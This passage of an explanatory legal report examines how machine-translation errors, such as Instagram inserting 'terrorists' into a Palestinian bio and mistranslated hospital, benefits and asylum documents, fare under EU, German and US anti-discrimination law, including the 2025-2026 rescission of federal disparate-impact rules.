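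On the known facts, her harassment claim would probably fail in Germany because the error did not last long enough. The claim would be much stronger if Meta had left the translation in place for weeks after the first complaints.

### Whether "Palestinian" is an ethnic origin

A claim of direct discrimination doesn't require a hostile environment, so it may suit the designer better. She would first have to show that the translator treated her differently because of her ethnic origin. The race directive doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, and Meta could argue that "Palestinian" is a nationality.

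German courts have dealt with the distinction between nationality and ethnic origin in disputes about airlines. In 2017 a Frankfurt court allowed Kuwait Airways to refuse an Israeli passenger. The Independent's *Kuwait Airways can refuse service to Israelis, German court rules* explains that German discrimination law covers race, ethnicity and religion but not nationality. In another case about an airline that refused Israeli citizens (Gesetze Bayern, 2020), a lower court accepted that unequal treatment based on nationality could be indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, but found no such discrimination in that case.

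The translator had only the text of a bio, whereas an airline can check a passenger's passport. Many people who call themselves Palestinian are citizens of Jordan, Israel or Germany, and others have no citizenship. In a bio, the word "Palestinian" is at least as likely to describe someone's family and culture as their legal nationality.

A recent judgment on a Danish law supports this reading. The law aimed to reduce public family housing in certain poor areas where more than half of the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, explains that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background, and that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough alone. The designer's bio combines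 the name of a people, their flag, the Arabic language and a religious phrase, so a court could quite easily conclude that it expresses an ethnic origin.

She might prefer to complain about religious discrimination, since many readers associate *alhamdulillah* with Islam. Unlike the EU directives, German law prohibits religious discrimination in many standard consumer contracts, so she could add this ground in Berlin.

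### Whether the insult is less favourable treatment

Instagram probably counts as a service for the same reasons as a free translation website. The race directive has no exception for media content, so Meta couldn't use the exclusions that limit claims about sex discrimination.

The designer would need a comparison, ideally with a bio containing "Jordanian", the Jordanian flag and the same Arabic phrase. If Instagram translated that bio correctly, she could show that it treated her worse than a Jordanian user. The published test compares her bio only with one that mentions no origin. She could rely on a hypothetical comparison, but an actual test is more persuasive, and users could no longer run one after Meta fixed the fault.

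Even with a good comparison, she would have to persuade the court that an insulting translation counts as treatment. In the Danish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said offensive and stigmatising classifications in a law, or in its preparatory documents, may establish less favourable treatment. This suggests words can sometimes be enough. But the Danish tenants also faced a higher risk of losing their homes, and a law carries the authority of the state. No court seems to have applied the same reasoning to a private company's software.

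The argument about unequal quality, which Weerts and colleagues make for services in general, supports her claim more directly. She used a translation feature, and it worked worse for her because of how she described herself. The disadvantage is also more serious than the few minutes of extra editing in the Italian biography case. Hacker and colleagues add that a disadvantage can be non-material, so she would not have to prove that she lost a client.

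Under EU law, Meta could not defend itself against a claim of direct discrimination by arguing that nobody decided to treat Palestinians differently. Weerts and colleagues mention a similar argument that, even if face recognition software never receives a person's race as an input, it is hard to say that its higher error rate for dark-skinned people has nothing to do with race. The designer's case is simpler, because the word "Palestinian" was part of the input and apparently helped to change the output.

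A court could still treat the case as indirect discrimination. Hacker and colleagues compare a generative system to a nightclub's use of bouncers, which is a neutral practice even if some bouncers discriminate. On that view, Meta could try to justify its translator as a whole. Helping people read each other's profiles is a legitimate aim, but a court would ask whether Meta could have prevented the insult. 404 Media notes that when Meta released another translation model in August 2023, the company acknowledged in its paper that such models can produce toxic output. A simple check could have withheld any translation that contained "terrorist" when the original didn't. It would miss subtler insults and sometimes block correct translations, but showing no translation is better than showing this one.

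The designer therefore has an arguable claim of direct discrimination, which is stronger than her claim of harassment. In Germany she could also rely on her personality right, which protects people from being falsely quoted. That claim avoids the question of ethnic origin, but compensation would again depend on how serious the violation was.

### American law and the need to prove intent

If the designer lived in California, at least three laws could be relevant. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin in places of public accommodation, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. Because it names national origin and religion, she would not have to prove that "Palestinian" is an ethnic origin. But a claim would be difficult because Instagram isn't a physical place. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber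 sued over anti-Muslim abuse in AOL's chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia held that the chat rooms were not places of public accommodation. Private claimants under Title II can obtain a court order but not damages, and an order would be of little use once Meta had fixed the error.

Section 1981, a federal law from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. It also covers the benefits of an existing contract, and it isn't limited to physical places. The designer could argue that Instagram's terms of use are a contract and that the translation feature is one of its benefits. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits discrimination based on Arab ancestry, but not discrimination based solely on religion or country of origin. She would therefore face much the same question about Palestinian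 identity as in Europe.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act seems to fit best. It applies to all kinds of businesses, covers ancestry, national origin and religion, and provides at least $4,000 in damages for a violation. California courts have applied it to online companies. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), an appeal court let a woman proceed with her claim that Facebook's tools used age and sex to decide who saw insurance advertisements.

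But claimants must prove intentional discrimination under section 1981 and, in a case like this, under the Unruh Act. The Supreme Court has never settled whether an unequal effect is enough under Title II. The published test helps the designer prove causation, because the insult disappeared when the word "Palestinian" and the flag were removed, but it does not show that anyone at Meta wanted this result. The claimant in *Liapes* could point to age and sex settings built into Facebook's tools. No one has found a comparable rule about Palestinians in the translator.

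If the researchers' theory about training data is correct, a claim that depends on intent would almost certainly fail. It could succeed if an employee had inserted the word deliberately, or perhaps if Meta had known about the error and chosen not to fix it. Knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it, but a long delay without a good reason could be evidence of intent. Meta's quick correction is evidence against it.

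Meta's internal records might reveal more, but an American claimant can normally demand them only after the court finds the complaint plausible, which here requires alleging facts that suggest intent. Meta would also invoke the immunity that federal law gives platforms for content supplied by others, though Meta's software, not the user, added "terrorists".

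## Machine translation in American hospitals and public offices

An American who complains about Instagram's translator usually has to prove that somebody meant to discriminate. A hospital patient has more protection because a federal rule specifically covers machine translation and requires a human to check important texts. People who apply for food stamps or a driving licence have no equivalent rule, and in 2025 and 2026 federal agencies withdrew much of the protection these applicants had.

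### When a human must check the translation

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes on grounds that include race, national origin and sex. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued regulations under it that require hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to give "meaningful access" to each patient with "limited English proficiency", meaning that the patient's main language isn't English and they have difficulty reading, writing, speaking or understanding it. Language help must be free, accurate and timely.

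In the Code of Federal Regulations, paragraph (c)(3) of *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201) covers machine translation. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text meets any one of three conditions. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Condition in the rule | Text that would probably meet it |
|---|---|
| The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access | A letter that refuses insurance cover and explains how to appeal |
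| Accuracy is essential | Instructions for taking a blood thinner at home |
| The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language | A leaflet that tells patients to call if they feel "under the weather" |

The conditions overlap, and a surgical consent form meets all of them. The condition about complex or non-literal language depends on how the English reads, not on what is at stake, so a single idiom can make even a fairly unimportant leaflet require review. Hospitals can still use unreviewed translations for such things as parking directions and opening hours. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, adds that hospitals should warn patients that these translations may contain errors. The letter is non-binding guidance.

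The reviewer must have shown that they can write and understand both languages. They must be able to translate specialised terms without omissions or additions, and they must keep patients' information confidential. A nurse doesn't qualify just by saying that she speaks Armenian.

Under the letter, a paramedic who has no other way to communicate in an emergency may use a translation app while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The regulation has no explicit emergency exception for machine translation, so the paramedic's employer depends on the office continuing to interpret it this way.

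The rule is less clear about speech. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes machine translation as text-based, but *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide for the National Health Law Program, includes speech-based tools. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation, and using a phone app for a planned consultation does not meet that requirement.

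This rule avoids most of the difficulties in the European cases. A patient doesn't have to compare herself with speakers of another language or show that the hospital had a motive. If a hospital hands out an unreviewed consent form in Tigrinya, it breaks the rule even if the translation is perfect. The help must also be accurate, so a bad translation still breaks the rule after review.

### Who must comply and who enforces the rule

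The regulations apply to health programmes that receive federal money, to HHS's own programmes, and to the insurance marketplaces and plans created under the Affordable Care Act. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, they cover virtually every organisation in the health care system, from hospitals and nursing homes to insurers and public health departments. The regulations also protect patients' companions, so a mother who reads only Armenian is entitled to instructions she can understand even if her child, the patient, speaks English.

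The HHS Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints. When deciding whether a hospital has provided meaningful access, its director must give "substantial weight" to the importance of the programme and of the particular communication, and also considers how well the hospital's written language procedures work. A mistranslated chemotherapy schedule therefore counts for more than a mistranslated newsletter, and a hospital that missed one letter despite a good procedure is better placed than one that never had a procedure. These factors apply to the general duty of meaningful access, but the duty to have a human review critical texts has no balancing test of its own.

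Patients' rights are less certain in court. Youdelman and de Kervor mention lawsuits only "in certain circumstances", and CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that it is unsettled whether Section 1557 allows disparate-impact claims. Even a patient who wins may get little, because the Supreme Court held in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that damages for emotional distress are not available under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. A patient who was badly frightened by a mistranslation but suffered no physical or financial harm would therefore do better to complain to the Office for Civil Rights.

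### How much accuracy varies by language

The rule treats all languages alike, but translation tools work better in some than in others. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira and colleagues ran twenty common discharge instructions through Google Translate in seven languages and had native speakers judge the results. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the translations kept the meaning of the English. The figure was 94 per cent for Spanish and 55 per cent for Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced ibuprofen with "anti-tank missile" in advice on what patients could take for pain.

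At those rates, a hospital that issued 1,000 instructions in each language would get about 60 wrong in Spanish and 450 wrong in Armenian, seven and a half times as many. The difference is even larger for a whole discharge sheet. If a sheet has ten instructions and the errors are independent, a Spanish speaker has a 54 per cent chance of getting an error-free sheet (0.94 to the power of ten), and an Armenian speaker has a chance of about 1 in 400. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, so the true chances would be somewhat better, and many of the errors would be harmless. Even so, the Spanish sheets probably needed checking too.

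The exact Armenian percentage is uncertain because the test used only twenty phrases, though chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Brewster and colleagues (2024) later found a similar pattern with ChatGPT, a general language model, when they compared it and Google Translate with professional translators on discharge instructions for children. Both tools came close to the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but did worse in Haitian Creole.

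The models on sale in late 2026 are far more capable than the tools in these tests, and their Armenian error rates are probably much lower. The ranking of languages by accuracy may change more slowly, since developers still have much more Spanish text to train on than Armenian or Haitian Creole. A hospital that plans to rely on a newer model should test it separately in each language its patients speak, because a good average can hide a poor result for a small group.

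The shortage of human translators makes machine translations harder to check. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), a report on hospitals and food stamp offices, identifies "overreliance on machine translation" and the difficulty of finding interpreters for less common languages as recurring problems. When software has had little text to learn from in a language, there may also be few people who can check its translations. A hospital can probably find a Spanish reviewer within an hour, but a Tigrinya reviewer might take days. Giving the Tigrinya speaker an English sheet wouldn't solve the problem, because the hospital owes each patient meaningful access.

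### Whether the review rule is still in force

The rule survived the changes of 2025 and 2026 and was still in the official code on 20 July 2026, although it looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but those parts concerned gender identity (LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*). HHS (2026) told health organisations in June that the "core protections" remained in effect.

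In July, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applied only to Title VI, so it did not change the review rule. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital could argue that if Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, HHS had no power to require human review regardless of intent. HHS could answer that Congress separately authorised it to write regulations under Section 1557. No court seems to have decided this point for the review rule.

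The more immediate risk is weak enforcement. Patients depend largely on the Office for Civil Rights, and its current leadership has said much more about intentional discrimination than about language access.

### How language came to stand for national origin

Suppose a public office in Los Angeles County handles food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor households buy groceries. It translates all its letters by machine, and nobody checks them. A letter tells an Armenian-speaking woman to send proof of her income *by* 5 March, but the Armenian version says *after* 5 March. She waits, misses the deadline and loses her benefits. The health care rule doesn't apply to her case. Her main federal protection is Title VI, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money.

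Title VI doesn't mention language, but the Supreme Court applied it to language in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about public schools in San Francisco. About 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who spoke no English were getting the same lessons as other pupils and no extra help. The Court held that this wasn't equal treatment, because pupils who couldn't understand the teacher were in effect shut out. It relied on federal regulations that prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, so the pupils didn't have to prove that the schools intended to exclude them.

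The same reasoning fits the food stamp office quite well. The office treats every household alike by running every letter through one tool, but some households get a letter that they can act on and others get a wrong date. More than 27 million people in the United States have limited English proficiency, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. (European law treats the link between language and ethnic origin differently, as the section on police and asylum cases explains.)

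### Why the woman can't sue over an unequal effect

The Supreme Court barred most lawsuits of this kind in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, who spoke Spanish, sued on behalf of people who could not take it. She relied on regulations under Title VI that prohibited "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect.

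The Court reasoned that individuals can sue to enforce Title VI's ban on discrimination, but that the ban covers only intentional discrimination. Another part of Title VI tells federal agencies to write regulations that put the ban into effect. The regulations on discriminatory effects prohibited conduct that the ban allowed, so the right to enforce the ban did not include a right to enforce those regulations. The Court found nothing else in Title VI that gave individuals such a right. It also acknowledged that later judgments had rejected the broad reading of the statute in *Lau*.

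The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After 2001 a person harmed by an unintended effect could therefore still complain to the agency that funded the office, though she couldn't sue the office herself. The agency could investigate and ultimately cut off funding. The woman in Los Angeles could have complained to the Department of Agriculture, which funds food stamps. The office's decision to send unreviewed translations is plausibly a "method of administration", and she could have pointed to its effect on Armenian speakers without having to prove hostility towards them.

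### What a complaint about Google Translate achieved

The closest real example is from Virginia, where the state health department wrote in English on its website in early 2021 that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required". Google Translate turned this into *la vacuna no es necesaria*, which a Spanish speaker can easily read as "the vaccine is not necessary". A human translator could have written *no es obligatoria* ("not compulsory"). WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website* reports that Latinos in Virginia were catching the virus at alarming rates at the time.

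The department defended the wording, saying that many Spanish speakers would understand it as intended. It was partly right, since the phrase is ambiguous and not plainly wrong, but a health department shouldn't be ambiguous about whether people need a vaccine during a pandemic. The error was in Spanish, the language that did best in the 2021 hospital test. The translation reads smoothly, so neither the website's staff nor its readers would have had much reason to suspect a mistake.

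MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* reports that the department got its translations mainly from Google Translate and three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services. Google cautioned medical providers against using the free tool for medical translations.

The American Translators Association's *Civil Rights Complaint Filed over Discriminatory Provision of COVID-19 Services* (May 2021) reported that the National Health Law Program had complained to several federal agencies about language barriers in COVID-19 services. Many of the complaint's examples involved offices that provided only English, such as a vaccination site in New York's Chinatown with no signs or intake questions in Chinese. Axios' *Trump's English-only order* (2025) reported that Virginia's health department had faced a civil rights "lawsuit" over Google Translate, but this seems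 to refer to the same complaint, which never went before a judge.

HHS, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency reviewed the COVID-19 messaging of 19 states, including Virginia, according to Slator's *Nineteen US States Wrap Up Audit of Language Access Compliance During Covid-19*. HHS (2024) announced the outcome almost three years after the complaint. The agencies had given the states' health or emergency departments online training on language access. There seems to have been no fine or settlement over the Virginia translation.

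The review rule did not exist in 2021, but under it the Virginia Department of Health would probably have needed a qualified translator for the page, since accuracy is essential in advice about a vaccine. In its *Language Translation Disclaimer*, the department accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of Google's translations. The disclaimer probably wouldn't help the department under the current rule, which requires the organisation using the tool to arrange a review. The HHS Office for Civil Rights expects a warning about errors only where the rule doesn't require a review, so a warning can't replace a required review.

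### English first, and machines for the rest

Federal policy used to push public offices towards better translation. In Executive Order 13166, issued in 2000, President Clinton told federal agencies to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access, and to make sure that organisations they funded did the same. In 2002 guidance, the Justice Department told those organisations to consider how many such people they served and how often, how important the service was, and what resources they had. A food stamp office in Los Angeles would have struggled to defend unreviewed machine-translated Armenian letters on those criteria, because the county has many Armenian speakers and the letters decide whether families can buy food.

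On 1 March 2025 President Trump revoked the 2000 order and designated English as the official language of the United States. His order, Executive Order 14224, doesn't require agencies to stop offering anything in other languages. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance in April, according to the National Immigration Law Center's commentary *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025).

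In a memo of 14 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi asked agencies to consider which programmes they could run entirely in English. For the remaining translations, she encouraged the "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", Nextgov reports in *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*. The memo gave little detail on managing the risks and didn't mention human review. A government website on translation technology had advised agencies to have a competent human translator check every translation. The Justice Department declined to comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should reduce the risks.

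The memo also recommended a notice on translated documents stating that the English version is authoritative, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. Such a notice would make things worse for the woman with the wrong deadline. The office could say she should have relied on the English letter, even though it sent her the Armenian one because she can't read English.

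The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* points out that the memo is addressed to federal agencies, not to the states, counties and hospitals they fund. The memo therefore didn't change the Los Angeles office's legal duties, but its view of the law would weaken her claim. Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025), a summary for families, quotes the memo's position that Title VI doesn't protect language proficiency "unless used as a deliberate proxy for discrimination". On that view, a bad Armenian letter is national-origin discrimination only if the office deliberately used the language barrier to keep Armenians out.

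### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

The memo left the regulations on discriminatory effects in place, but the Department of Justice (2025) removed its own on 10 December without first inviting public comment. It deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, and similar wording about where organisations place their facilities. The Justice Department coordinates Title VI for the whole government, and other agencies soon copied the change.

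| Federal department | Date of the change | Examples of what it funds |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 10 December 2025 | Police, victim services |
| Transportation | 11 June 2026 | Buses, roads, driver safety |
| Agriculture | 17 June 2026 | Food stamps, school meals |
| Labor | 2 July 2026 | Job centres, unemployment offices |
| Health and Human Services | 23 July 2026 (announced) | Hospitals, clinics, Medicaid |

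The Department of Transportation (2026) deleted almost the same words as the Justice Department and stated that it will no longer take any Title VI action based on disparate impact. Alabama's licensing department had received money from both when Martha Sandoval sued, and both have now removed the regulations she relied on. PolicyRisk's *USDA Ends Unintentional Discrimination Penalties Overnight* describes the Agriculture Department's version, which matters most to the woman in Los Angeles. National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) covers the Labor Department's change, which affects people who claim unemployment benefits.

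HHS followed in July, with immediate effect. In December 2025, Youdelman and de Kervor correctly wrote in their guide that HHS's Title VI regulations prohibited unintentional discrimination, but that part is now out of date. For hospitals, the review rule under Section 1557 replaces much of the lost protection. An HHS-funded office that provides something other than health care, such as childcare support, has no such rule.

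A federal complaint about the Armenian letter would now have to show intent. HHS and the Justice Department say unequal outcomes can still be evidence of intent, but figures showing that Armenian speakers lose their benefits more often would rarely be enough. The office can say it bought one tool for all languages to save money. If it paid for human review only in Spanish, it could cite the much larger number of Spanish speakers. The woman would have a real case if internal emails showed that managers kept the faulty translations because they wanted fewer Armenian applicants. Proof that they knew about the errors and did nothing would help, though the office would say it was careless rather than hostile.

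### The government's reasons

The government argues mainly from the text of the statute. Title VI bans discrimination and tells agencies to write regulations to "effectuate" that ban. The Supreme Court has held that the ban covers only intentional discrimination, and in *Sandoval* it noted "considerable tension" between that reading and the regulations on effects. The Department of Justice adds that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 judgment, courts look for the single best meaning of a statute and no longer defer to an agency's reading. It concludes that regulations against unintended effects create a new and much broader ban instead of effectuating the existing one.

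It also argues on constitutional grounds that an organisation that could be liable for unequal outcomes has a reason to count people by race and adjust its decisions to even out the results, which may itself be unlawful discrimination. HHS makes the same point about doctors and hospitals, and says it will not pressure them to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

The Department of Justice considered three objections. It accepted that looking at effects can sometimes uncover hidden intent, but thought the legal problems and compliance costs outweighed this benefit. It rejected keeping a narrower version of the regulations for areas such as education or housing because it concluded that any version would conflict with the statute. It doubted that many people relied on the regulations, because its enforcement since 2001 had been "minimal and sporadic". Between 2020 and 2024 it had just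 over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews, compared with about 21,600 grants in four years, and it did not record how many involved only disparate impact.

The statutory argument is serious because the Supreme Court had doubted these regulations for more than twenty years. The argument about racial balancing seems much weaker for translation. An office that has someone check its Armenian letters only needs to ask which language a person reads, which it has to know anyway to send the right letter. It doesn't need to sort applicants by race or take anything from English speakers.

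The reasons for the language policy are different. Bondi said it would cut waste and "promote assimilation over division", and the memo presents machine translation as a cheap way to overcome language barriers. The cost argument has some force, because a county that can't afford human translators for thirty languages might have to choose between machine translation and no translation. Michael Boyce, who works on AI for the civic technology group U.S. Digital Response, told Nextgov that leaving government documents untranslated also carries risks.

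But an unreviewed translation can be worse than none. Someone who gets an English letter she can't read knows she needs help and may ask a neighbour or call the office, but she has no reason to ask if the letter is in fluent Armenian and gives the wrong date. Sonny Hashmi, a former procurement official, told Nextgov that accuracy generally gets worse in specialised texts such as legal and policy documents, which are what benefits offices send. A sensible compromise would let offices use machine translation freely for general information but have a human check any letter that contains a deadline, a decision or a right of appeal. The health care rule already requires roughly this.

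### What the critics and the states reply

Critics of the new policy mostly accept that the president can change instructions to federal agencies, but deny that he can change the civil rights statutes. NILC calls the designation of English symbolic, and *Know Your Rights*, from the California legal aid group CRLA, tells readers that offices with federal funding must still provide language access. This is correct, because Title VI remains law and other statutes also deal with language. But many of the guides predate the 2026 rules and overstate the current legal position of someone harmed by an unintended error. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit care providers, concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

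The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that for 60 years the regulations let communities challenge harmful delays and poorer access to care without having to prove a motive. A president approved the Justice Department's main regulation on disparate impact in 1966, and Congress never repealed it, so critics of the rescission can say that Congress accepted the regulation as a legitimate way to enforce Title VI. The government draws the opposite conclusion, because Congress also had many chances to write disparate impact into the statute and never did.

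In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, published a joint defence of disparate-impact liability. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* calls it a longstanding and constitutional tool that can "smoke out" disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice. The attorneys general stress that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law Congress has passed. This argument works well for employment, because Congress put disparate impact into the statute, but less well for Title VI, because the protection against unintended effects came from the agencies' own regulations, which they can generally repeal.

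Their position is strongest on state law, which no federal department can repeal. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits public bodies from using "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, nearly the same words that the federal departments have now deleted. Unlike the federal regulations after *Sandoval*, it lets individuals sue. California prohibits discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations cover unintended effects. Individuals can ask a court for an order, so the woman in Los Angeles could seek one requiring the office to check its Armenian letters. She would need evidence that the errors affect Armenian speakers as a group, and a test like the one in the 2021 hospital study would help.

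Many places also regulate translation directly. The Migration Policy Institute's *New Frameworks for Language Access* counts language access laws or policies in 13 states, the District of Columbia and more than 60 localities. These laws and policies generally cover interpreters and written translations and name an office to supervise the work.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights has asked Congress to consider turning the revoked order of 2000 into a statute, with a test much like the one in the withdrawn guidance. It also wants agencies to introduce quality controls for machine translation and AI, but it can only investigate and recommend. A more modest bill from January 2026 would reopen LEP.gov, a government website on language access that the Justice Department had suspended, and create a system for complaints about language barriers, according to The Washington Times (2026).

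If the woman lived in a state without such laws, she would still have two options. The federal food stamp statute requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material where a substantial number of low-income households speak another language. The statute doesn't mention machine translation, but she could argue that a letter with the wrong deadline isn't usable material. She could also appeal the loss of her benefits at a hearing, where she would need to show only that the office misinformed her about the date. Winning could restore her food stamps within weeks, but the office could go on sending the same faulty letter to everyone else.

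## Mistranslations relied on by police and asylum officials

In a hospital or a benefits office, the person who needs a translation usually reads it. Police officers and asylum officials also use machine translation to read what a suspect or an applicant has written. If the translation is wrong, they may arrest the suspect or refuse the applicant protection because of something that person never wrote.

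### The arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He was smiling and holding a coffee and a cigarette. He captioned it with an Arabic phrase that means roughly "good morning". Facebook's translation tool turned the phrase into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

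*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the man's arrest "on suspicion of incitement" and said officers soon released him because the suspicion was false. The bulldozer had made the post look more suspicious, because attackers had used bulldozers before. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* reports that Facebook apologised to the man and his family. Facebook's statement didn't explain the error.

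Commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log's post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried to explain the mistranslation. The word seems to be short for a colloquial phrase wishing that God give people a good morning. Some commenters thought the software had confused it with a similar-looking word for "slaughter" or "hurt". Another found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". One suspected that the greeting is more common in spoken than in formal Arabic, so the software's training data may have included few examples of it. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the mistake in seconds, whatever its cause.

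### Errors in asylum files

Asylum seekers often have little evidence except their own account. Officials and judges therefore compare what an applicant said at different times, and a small discrepancy can make a true story look invented.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She told American officials that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A judge rejected her claim because the two accounts differed. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator working with her, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

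In 2023, the news site Context reported other errors in American asylum papers, including names that were turned into months of the year. One applicant, whom it calls Carlos, had fled gangs in Brazil and spent six months in immigration detention. He couldn't read or write, so he dictated his application in Portuguese into a tablet with a translation app. The English version gave the wrong city and state and reversed some sentences. His later translator thinks these errors are why his first attempts to get out of detention failed. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a third case, in which an applicant said she had been abused by *mi jefe*, a common expression for one's father. A machine translated it as "my boss", which would make violence at home look like a problem at work.

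All three accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, a group that supplies human translators and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. The errors are plausible, but the group's estimates of their frequency are rough and do not come from a systematic count. One of its translators told Context's source that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of his Afghan cases. Another told Rest of World that relying on machines would make at least 40 per cent of decisions wrong.

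It also matters who used the tool. Carlos used the app himself because he had no other way to complete the form, so a claim against the authorities would have to focus on their failure to give him better help. But if an official runs an applicant's letter through a tool and relies on the result, the authority has made the translation part of its own decision.

### What authorities use now

Few authorities publish which translation tools they use or how often. Rest of World notes that in 2019 the news organisation ProPublica found instructions for American immigration officers to check applicants' social media posts with Google Translate. Large translation companies that offer machine translation also have contracts with the immigration agencies, though this doesn't show that the agencies use it in asylum cases. The American border agency has its own translation app, CBP Translate, which uses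 Google's software.

Police use is easier to observe. KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (August 2026) described an officer in Washington state whose body camera translated a conversation with a driver. The station presented the stop as a success, and for a routine roadside conversation, machine translation may well be better than gestures and a few shared words.

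Britain provides the best recent evidence of how carefully an asylum authority checks AI output, although the evidence concerns summaries, not translations. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of the summaries in an earlier pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. Later checks found a higher error rate. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22 per cent. Specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced from April to July. Applicants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

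No asylum authority seems to have published a similar check of its machine translations. An applicant who suspects that a tool works badly in her language would therefore have to find a test or pay for one herself.

### Three possible complaints of discrimination

A mistranslation isn't discriminatory just because it harms someone from a minority. One commenter on Language Log complained that Facebook had for months translated a Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas". The tool evidently made mistakes in the majority's language too. To show discrimination, a lawyer would have to connect the error, or the way officials handled it, to a group.

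One argument is that the tool works worse for a particular ethnic group. A translator told Rest of World that the tools he tested failed on military ranks and on some words for relatives in Dari dialects. Those words can decide a case, for example when a former soldier says he served alongside American forces. But a court would want error rates for the tool the officials used. Google told Context that it tests each of its 133 languages to a high standard, and a few bad translations don't disprove that.

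The lawyer could instead accuse the officials of checking some people's translations less carefully than others'. This seems the better argument about the 2017 arrest. Arabic is one of the main languages of the region, so finding someone to read a greeting can't have been hard. If the police normally had a human check a threatening post in Russian but not one in Arabic, they would be treating people differently themselves, whatever the quality of the software. However, the officers may have trusted every translation equally. Nobody has published a comparison, and the police hold the records needed to make one.

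A third possible complaint is discrimination based on language itself. People who write in the authority's language have their own words considered, while everyone else depends on a translation. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) examines how this affects asylum seekers in the United States who speak Indigenous languages of Latin America. The immigration courts' figures show large differences.

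| Applicant's recorded language | Lost their case, 2000 to mid-2025 | Lost their case, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 58% | 48% |
| Spanish | 74% | 59% |
| K'iche' | 83% | 75% |
| K'anjob'al | 86% | 79% |
| Q'eqchi' | 87% | 73% |

The last three are Mayan languages. Becker attributes the gap only partly to missing interpreters. Officials also press people to continue in Spanish, record them as Spanish speakers, or distrust stories that aren't told in the court's question-and-answer format. Unreliable software could add to these problems, but the figures don't measure its effect.

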